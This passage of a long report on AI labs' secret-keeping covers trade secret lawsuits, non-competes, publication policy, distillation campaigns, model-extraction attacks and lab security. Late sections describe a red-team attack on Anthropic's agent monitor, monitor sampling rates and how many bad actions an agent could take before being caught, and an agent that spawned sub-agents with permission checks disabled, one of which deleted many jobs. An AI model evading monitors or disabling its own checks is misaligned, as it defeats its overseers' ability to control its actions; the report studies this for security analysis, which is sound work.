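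California, where most of the leading US labs have their headquarters, doesn't allow a lab to stop researchers from joining a competitor until their knowledge is out of date. Such a restriction could avoid many of these difficulties, but Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that restrains someone from working in a lawful profession. Since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states.

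Some other states offer a substitute, known as inevitable disclosure. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months, reasoning that he could hardly do the new job without drawing on PepsiCo's plans. California's courts rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would in effect turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement that the employee had never signed. Beck Reed Riden notes that a trade secret owner in California has to prove actual acquisition, disclosure or use, however likely future use may seem. The federal act also forbids judges to restrict someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

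English courts draw a similar line between trade secrets and an employee's skill. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that a former employee must still protect trade secrets, even memorised ones, but may use less sensitive confidential information that has become part of their own skill and knowledge. The main difference is that English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, held some departing staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said that DeepMind researchers were contacting him in despair, and urged people not to sign such contracts.

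From a security point of view, a paid waiting period looks cheap. At DeepMind's rate of departure, a team of 20 loses two or three people a year. If each costs $1 million to keep idle for a year, the lab spends $2 million to $3 million to delay the leak, a small fraction of the $100 million that Amodei thought a few lines of code might be worth. The researchers' skills also become less current during a year away from a fast-moving field. In 2023 the British government proposed a limit of three months, which would still outlast the value of some training tricks but not that of an important change of architecture.

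The delay also helps only if everyone who knows the insight is subject to it. Google DeepMind has researchers in California too. If five people in London and one in Mountain View know a technique, the one in Mountain View can take it to a competitor next week, even if the other five have to wait.

### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in quick succession, and nearly all of them went to OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), OpenAI's lawyers. xAI alleged that OpenAI had recruited its staff to get xAI's secrets. The table draws on Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) and Belanger's *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (2026).

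| Former employee | What xAI alleged |
|---|---|
| Xuechen Li, engineer | Uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account and gave a presentation to OpenAI while it was recruiting him |
| Jimmy Fraiture, engineer | Copied source code and a recording of a staff meeting with Musk |
| Two employees | Kept work chats on their own devices and later shared them with an unidentified third party |
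| One employee | Tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI |
| A finance executive | Joined OpenAI after learning what he knew about data centres at xAI |
| Two employees | Left for OpenAI |

OpenAI asked Judge Rita Lin to dismiss the case. In deciding such a request, a judge assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a valid claim. On 24 February 2026 Lin ruled that they did not. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote. xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but it had not sued them in this case.

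xAI's best attempt to connect OpenAI with the copying was a set of messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. One OpenAI recruiter had been in touch with both Li and Fraiture. Four hours after Li downloaded the source code, the recruiter sent him the message "nw!", Belanger reports. xAI read this as an excited "no way!" and OpenAI as "no worries". Lin found that even on xAI's reading, nothing showed that the recruiter had asked for the files or opened them. She also worried about the effect on other employers. If OpenAI were liable for what recruits did before they arrived, any company could face a lawsuit for hiring someone who had secretly taken files from a previous job.

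Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. She refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate, reasoning that the company should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint focused on Li's presentation. xAI alleged that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning techniques that Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025.

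On 15 June Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't bring the same claims again. She wrote that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, xAI had at most described passively receiving information, which does not break the federal act. In July xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. A judge can order this if a claim was made in bad faith, but seldom does.

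Lin's reasoning leaves a bigger gap for insights than for code. A candidate can give away a valuable idea in a minute of a job interview. If a candidate accidentally reveals a secret technique and the interviewers have no reason to think it is secret, the old lab has no claim against the new one. A future plaintiff might argue that interviewers at a leading lab may have more reason to know a technique is secret than most employers would, because they are among the few people who can recognise a valuable unpublished technique.

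The case is weak evidence about how much knowledge moved from xAI to OpenAI. It ended before xAI could examine OpenAI's files, so no court has decided whether OpenAI used xAI's ideas.

### The separate suit against Li

xAI had sued Li himself a month before it sued OpenAI. Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and had access across the whole of xAI's technology, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. xAI alleges that he uploaded its data on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later. It also says that he sold about $7 million of his shares shortly before he quit and later admitted in writing, with a lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports. Li denies wrongdoing. If xAI's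 account is right, he signed the usual declaration that he had returned or deleted everything, and it was false.

The legal response was fast for such a case. The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room on 27 August, xAI sued the next day, and Lin issued a temporary restraining order on 2 September. The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

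xAI also weakened its case against OpenAI by keeping Li from working there. Beck Reed Riden points out that because Li never started the job, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge through him. A lab that cares more about preventing the use of a secret than about proving it later and winning damages should still prefer this outcome.

The suit against Li was still active in June 2026. It has moved slowly, partly because of the criminal investigation. Li's lawyers argued that telling xAI where he had stored its data could help prosecutors, and Lin allowed him to invoke his right against self-incrimination question by question. This may prevent xAI from learning whether anyone else has a copy, which is what it most needs to know.

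### Waymo v. Uber

Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, had much better evidence when it sued Uber in February 2017. Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, had left in January 2016 to start a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that August. In December a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board, which looked much like Waymo's. Waymo searched its logs and found that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files to his laptop weeks before he resigned.

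xAI could point only to copied files, while Waymo could also point to an engineer who had gone on to run Uber's programme and to a physical part that resembled its own. In May 2017 Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and take Levandowski off the work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue, and Uber fired him soon afterwards. The companies settled in February 2018, five days into the trial, so no jury decided whether Uber had used any of Waymo's confidential information. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million and promised not to use that information.

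Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019 with 33 counts of theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. In August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison and called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Levandowski never served the sentence, because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

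An AI lab can't count on finding evidence like the circuit board. Waymo's engineers recognised the part at a glance in a drawing by Uber's supplier, but a training technique is hard to identify from a model's billions of weights, and even the model's developers can't fully explain how it works. Courts have accepted indirect evidence in earlier software cases, such as the same odd bugs in a rival's program. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a start-up demonstrated advanced self-driving abilities ten weeks after an engineer left WeRide. An expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the judge granted an injunction.

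AI-accelerated research will weaken the argument that fast progress suggests theft. A lab's agents might write and test in ten weeks what used to take a team a year. An accused lab could probably use its agents' logs to show how they reached the result, but the logs wouldn't show whether the person who set the task already knew the answer.

### What the remedies achieved

| Case | Files copied | First formal action | Delay | Result |
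|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | July 2025 (alleged) | Restraining order, September 2025 | 39 days | Still active in June 2026 |
| Waymo v. Uber | December 2015 | Injunction, May 2017 | About 17 months | Settlement, February 2018 |
| Broadcom's engineer | July 2020 | Indictment, November 2021 | About 16 months | Eight months in prison, September 2022 |

Kim started at a Chinese chip start-up less than two weeks after leaving Broadcom. He repeatedly looked at the stolen files while writing test plans and design documents for his new employer. The start-up could have benefited from the files for more than a year before a grand jury indicted him, and his US prison sentence did not undo any benefit it had gained.

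Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, may produce the strictest controls so far, though it concerns consumer devices, not AI models. Apple accuses former employees of taking confidential product information. At a hearing in October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar its use (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI, which denies the allegations, then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Hours before the hearing, OpenAI accused a former employee of sending more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and then returning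 to Apple. Apple says it has found no evidence of this.

None of these remedies clearly restored secrecy. The order against Li came closest, because it arrived within weeks and kept him out of the rival lab. If the only copies were on devices the FBI seized and accounts xAI could check, xAI may have regained control of its code. The settlement with Uber provided a promise and a great deal of money, but money can't give a lab back the time it wanted for safety work.

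### Deterrence against free movement

Trade secret law might still have most of its effect by deterring people who never appear in court. Li lost a job at OpenAI within weeks and became the subject of a criminal investigation. Levandowski escaped prison but went bankrupt after arbitrators ordered him to pay Google $179 million. Engineers with good careers have strong reason to avoid the same outcome, and employers have good reason to tell recruits to leave their files behind. Nobody knows how many thefts this prevents, but it probably prevents some copying, which matters most for weights and large codebases.

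Trade secret law does much less to protect what departing staff remember than the documents they might take. A lab that wants a rival's ideas can hire the person who had them, at high pay, without ever asking for a document. Sam Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure that Meta disputed. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, and that Silicon Valley grew up there partly because of laws that let people leave for a competitor (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026). He added that taking and using confidential documents would be a problem.

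There is decent evidence that free movement of staff helps a field as a whole. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, and Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that its inventors then changed jobs about 8% less than inventors in comparable states. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) found that when a state made non-competes easier to enforce, patenting fell by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a year-long ban on competing would have delayed a company they set up partly out of concern for safety.

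These studies measured the effects of non-competes, not trade secret law, which lets people change jobs as long as they leave the secrets behind. So the two claims conflict less than they seem to. The law can deter copying without much harm to the field, and the field can benefit from researchers who carry their skills from lab to lab. The remaining conflict is over specific ideas that people remember. When those ideas spread, everyone's research goes faster, but the lab that had them first loses its lead.

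A Californian lab that wants to keep such ideas to itself for a year or two therefore has to rely mainly on limiting how many people know them and persuading those people to stay. Persuasion can be very expensive. In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the start-up Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, three years after he left.

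## Publications and products: what a lab reveals by operating

Even a lab with secure files and loyal staff reveals a good deal by publishing papers and selling access to its models. Rivals read the announcements, open an account and test the model. The lab decides how much detail to release, and if it releases enough, a rival can copy the result.

### What outsiders can learn

When a lab publishes research or releases a product, it reveals at least that something works. Suppose a rival has ten ideas for making models reason better, only one of them is right, and each takes two months to test. If the rival tests them one at a time, it finds the right one after 11 months on average. If another lab's product makes it obvious which idea is right, the rival needs only two months. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the training method secret but published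 a chart showing that o1 scored higher the longer it worked on a problem. Other labs then knew where to put their effort, and some had comparable models within months.

A benchmark score also shows how well an idea works and on which tasks. A big jump in mathematics scores with no change in general knowledge suggests that the lab changed the model's later training rather than its size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think outsiders could infer part of a new model's architecture from its published scores, or from its answers and response times.

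Speed gives a clue to size, because chips have to read all the weights they use from memory each time they run the model. If the model produces r tokens a second for one user, the chips together read B bytes a second, and each pass through the weights yields k tokens, the weights in use take up at most

k × B / r bytes.

Eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips can read about 27 terabytes a second from memory, so a model that generates 100 tokens a second on them, one token per pass, can use no more than about 270 gigabytes of weights per pass. If speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, the limit rises to about 800 gigabytes. Outsiders also seldom know how many chips a lab uses. Prices are ambiguous too. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% and said that it was the same model, served more efficiently. Competitors learned that large savings were possible, but some of the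 cut may have come out of OpenAI's profit margin.

With most new models, labs also publish a system card that describes the model's tests and risks. The law now requires some of this disclosure. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed a mistake that any rival could then check for in its own data. Transcripts from one of the company's experiments had got into the training data, and early versions of the model had picked up details of fictional misbehaving AIs from them.

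A paper can reveal a lab's whole method, including what failed. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a paper that explained how it had trained its reasoning model R1 and described two approaches it had tried without success. Released code reveals even more because it shows the many small decisions that a paper leaves out.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce reviews of publications only at ISL4. That seems late, since reading a paper takes no skill in espionage. A lab at ISL3 could search its employees' desks and still publish its secret methods in a journal.

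### From open papers to internal review

The leading labs started to withhold work well before they had anything like ISL4. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and that sharing safety research would become more important. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, architecture and mix of data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been wrong. OpenAI has since published mainly test results, system cards and safety research. When it released two open-weight models in August 2025, it described their architecture but withheld the training data.

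Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every large competitor then built on it. Google DeepMind has since become more careful about publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported stricter vetting of papers, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

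Researchers also said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Unlike an embargo on a training method, which protects a lead, suppressing an unflattering comparison protects a reputation and deprives customers and safety researchers of evidence.

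The embargo may also have led some of DeepMind's staff to leave. Zeki, a firm that tracks AI researchers' careers, suggested that the new rules had weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who care about research, according to Fortune (2026). Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The only evidence of a link is that the departures and the rules came at about the same time, and Anthropic, the most popular destination, publishes little about how it makes its models more capable. Still, an embargo can undermine its own purpose if it drives even a few researchers to a rival, because they may bring the withheld ideas with them before the six months are up.

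Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish capabilities research, because it does not want to speed up AI progress, but that it publishes a good deal on alignment and interpretability. Its disclosures about AI-accelerated research follow the same pattern. It revealed Claude's share of the work, then redacted the parts of METR's assessment that might have helped other developers.

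Two measures give a rough idea of how much AI companies still disclose. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or two to three a month combined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect changes in the questions. Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Disclosure also varied widely between companies, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI 14.

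### Reading weights through the interface

Researchers once worried more about customers working out the weights themselves. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that this was easy for simple models sold as online services. Each answer from a logistic regression with n weights and a constant gives one linear equation, so n + 1 well-chosen questions reveal the whole model.

Language models are far too large and complicated to reconstruct in full from their outputs, but Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer turns h internal numbers, where h is the model's width, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The list of scores may have 50,000 entries, but it can vary in only h independent directions, so anyone who collects enough lists can work out h. OpenAI and Google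 restricted access to the detailed scores that had made this possible. The method did not recover the deeper layers. The campaigns of 2026 targeted ordinary answers, which a lab can't withhold from its customers.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A lab usually goes through these steps:

1. It collects questions that cover the abilities it wants.
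2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running any code to see if it works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.
5. It tests the student and collects more examples where the student is weak.

In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

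−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gives that token. In the version Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student also learns the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives, which carry more information. A customer usually sees only the chosen tokens, and so needs more examples. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the student learns from the grades. DeepSeek used Claude this way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

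DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two models with 32 billion weights each. One was trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, and solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The other learned by trial and error, without R1's answers, and solved 47%. Far fewer examples can be enough, as Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They trained a model of the same size on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on the same competition.

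Others have found distillation disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) reports that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style convincingly but gained little ability on tasks outside the training examples. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that models built on such "fragile foundations" might be unreliable, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The results are easier to reconcile if distillation mostly brings out skills that the student model is nearly ready to learn. A weak model would then learn mostly the teacher's style, while a lab that already has a strong model would gain a great deal. Nearly all the companies that US labs accused in 2026 had strong models.

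### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using distillation to steal American capabilities, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. Google also said that month that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property, according to Lawfare. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

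The US government addressed the matter in April in a memo from Kratsios. TechRadar reports that a State Department cable asked diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven labs.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
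| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; resold access to US models through a shell company |
| SenseTime | None reported | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

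The September counts cover different kinds of activity. Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own, and they saved at least some of this traffic for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

Alibaba's total also grew quickly. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June in an earlier letter to US lawmakers. If both figures are right, Alibaba averaged over two million exchanges a day for the next eight weeks. That is possible, since Anthropic measured a peak of nearly three million a day, but Anthropic may also have since traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

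Anthropic was the victim of these campaigns, and it cites them to argue for the chip export limits it has long supported. US intelligence has since backed its main claim. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the extraction.

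The agencies probably overstate the role of distillation when they call it the core of these companies' strategy. They note, for example, that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost left out the data it had obtained by distillation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the figure covered only the final training run, and that analysts put DeepSeek's hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek would not have spent that much if it had needed only the outputs of other companies' models.

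China's commerce ministry said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral, common practice, said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. By mid-October the US government had not put any of them on the Entity List, its export blacklist, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

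Anthropic and the ministry both call distillation legitimate, and Anthropic uses it to make cheaper versions of its own models. Anthropic objects to distillation without permission and to the use of false identities and stolen payment cards. The ministry's statement did not address the false identities or stolen cards, which could also matter under trade secret law because fraud may count as improper means.

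### Defences, and what they cost everyone else

| Defence | Effect on distillation | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding or summarising the model's reasoning | Makes saved answers less useful for training | They can't see where an answer went wrong |
| Blocking edits to earlier parts of a conversation | Closes a common way to expose hidden reasoning | Developers may have to rebuild software that trims or rewrites long conversations |
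| Identity checks | Makes fake accounts harder to run | They give up some privacy or lose access |
| Software that detects suspicious patterns | Stops large, repetitive campaigns | Some honest customers get blocked |
| Secretly altering answers to suspects | Spoils the training data | Some honest customers get worse answers without knowing it |

A model's reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it shows the student model how to reach an answer. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Claude now summarises its reasoning too. This makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. Anthropic reports that one lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find any that would reveal its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on those that worked. Hiding reasoning also makes it harder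 for outside safety researchers to tell why a model behaved as it did.

Bans have had a similarly limited effect. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them, and it shares technical evidence with other labs and cloud companies.

Detection works best against very large campaigns. It would probably miss a lab that wanted only the 1,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used, since a busy software company might send that many requests in a morning. Even a good detector can also flag more honest customers than distillers. If 5,000 of a service's million accounts belong to distillers, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else will flag 4,500 distillers and 4,975 honest customers. Customers who are blocked can complain.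 But the US agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive without telling them, and an honest customer who got altered answers would have no way to know.

In the most encouraging case, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up because filters that Anthropic had built to stop cyber misuse, rather than distillation, kept interfering. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. One lab's defences may therefore only shift distillation to other labs' models, unless those labs have comparable defences.

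### Keeping the best model inside

Customers can't distil a model that a lab never offers them. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. This is weak evidence that restricting access prevents distillation, because distillers could use Fable, a closely related model, instead. An internal model can still leak in other ways, such as through an insider who saves its answers.

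A released model exposes only part of the advance behind it. Customers can use its skills and copy some of them by training another model on its outputs, but they don't see the weights, the training code or the failed experiments. If the advance is a better training method, copying the model this way captures some of the benefit for one generation, and the copier has to repeat the process for the next. But if the advance is a skill, such as finding flaws in software, anyone who can get past the filters can use it once the model is released.

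When a lab sells access to a model that can do research, its customers also gain research labour. Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study model architectures, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. None of this work required distillation, so a lab that sells its best research model speeds up its rivals' research as well as its own, even if it prevents distillation completely.

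The lab can delay all this by using a model internally before it sells it. If it waits h months, and rivals need another d months to distil the model, product observation gives it a lead of

L = h + d.

Suppose d is three months and the protective work takes eight months. The lab then has to keep the model to itself for more than five months. If the model would have earned $1 billion a month, the delay costs over $5 billion, and customers may go to a competitor in the meantime. The lab also can't count on a long d. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

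A lab that sells nothing has to rely on investors or a government for money. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product, so investors will fund a secretive lab for a while. A lab with much larger computing bills probably needs customers. It could keep its best model internal and sell a smaller one, but labs often make their small models by distilling their big ones, so some of the best model's capabilities would still reach the public.

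### Publishing safety research

A lab has a reason to want rivals to copy its safety research, because a method that makes models more honest does nothing for models whose developers don't use it. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. This matters more for a safety claim than for a training trick, because a lab can soon tell from a model's scores if a trick doesn't work.

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make AI systems follow people's intentions. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Interpretability research can have the same effect. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", a mechanism that models use to continue a pattern they have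 already seen. By the end of that year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had used a task that tests this ability to help design H3, an architecture meant to compete with the transformer.

People disagree about how much harm this does. Critics of the human feedback work say it made chatbots commercially useful and so set off the present race. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that it had brought powerful AI forward only slightly, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. The dispute depends on how soon someone else would have published the same idea, which nobody can test.

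A lab can at least ask how publishing would affect both its lead and the protective work. Suppose it has a lead of ten months and the work will take eleven. Publishing a method shortens the lead to eight months, but outside researchers improve the method and cut the work to seven, so the lab now has enough time. If they save only one month, the work takes ten months and the shortfall grows from one month to two, so the lab should not have published. Publication makes most sense for research that many outsiders can build on and that does little to advance capabilities, such as a test for deception.

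Labs can also share research without publishing it. Conjecture, a London AI start-up, adopted a policy in 2022 that sorts its projects into secret, private and public, with private work open to chosen groups. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Both exchanges concern tests and warnings. A lab reveals much less by sharing a test that a model failed than by sharing the training method that fixed the failure, though other labs may need the method more.

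Sharing a secret method among labs would again increase the number of people who know it. If five labs each showed it to 40 people, 200 people would know it, enough to make a spy likely at Dean's rate. Sharing safety methods only among American labs would also leave out the companies that the US government accuses of distillation. Those companies may have the most use for the methods because, according to Anthropic, Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from it.

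## How well labs are protected, and what they have promised

No leading AI lab has published a full independent audit of its security. Some hold standard certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which show that an auditor found sound general practice but not that the lab could stop a particular class of attacker. The public evidence comes from a few outsiders who saw part of a lab's defences, from former staff, and from the labs themselves. Most of it suggests that the leading labs can stop ordinary criminals but not a determined state.

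### What outsiders have seen

METR had the best access, though only to a small part of one lab's defences. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This account comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page document. Anthropic also admits that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but it left the details out of the document's public version.

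One monitor checked 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents took, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model used tools. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all fell in the 0.2% category. At that rate, if the monitor picks actions independently, an agent would have to take about 350 bad actions before there was an even chance that the monitor had checked one, though it may need only one action to copy a valuable insight.

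In another incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, but it might not have noticed if the sub-agent had copied files instead.

Lisa Thiergart, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading labs were between WSL2 and WSL3. Dean's 2025 forecast gave the same range, with start-ups near the bottom and large technology companies near the top. Thiergart works with security staff from several labs, so the estimate is probably well informed. But neither Thiergart nor Dean has published evidence for each lab, and a lab can be at WSL3 in one respect and WSL1 in another.

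In 2023, while working at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo that called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign governments, and he later shared it with board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the memo was part of the reason, which OpenAI denies. He has a grievance against the company, but a *New York Times* report from July 2024 supports some of his account. Early in 2023, a hacker who apparently acted alone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. This may be the clearest public example of an outsider stealing algorithmic insights from a leading lab.

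OpenAI has since tightened its security. The *Financial Times* story that SiliconANGLE relayed in 2025 also described fingerprint checks at some office doors, computers kept offline, and a network that blocks unapproved outside connections.

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI risk, relied mostly on interviews. For a 2024 report that the State Department commissioned, it spoke to more than 200 people, including employees of frontier labs. Many technical staff privately thought their own lab couldn't withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. For a second report, in April 2025, Gladstone's founders toured a large data centre with former special forces personnel. They also heard that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading technology company's AI data centre. Much of the second report is about sabotage and parts made in China.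 Gladstone names neither its sources nor most of the companies, so readers can't check whether the worst stories are typical.

Published ratings give the least information about security. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. Its expert panel used public documents and a survey of the companies to grade six areas, none of which was security. A company could therefore raise its grade by publishing a better policy without improving its security.

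### Which attackers Anthropic expects to stop

Anthropic has been unusually frank about the limits of its security. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it wrote that its current protections, which it calls ASL-3, should protect model weights from most criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

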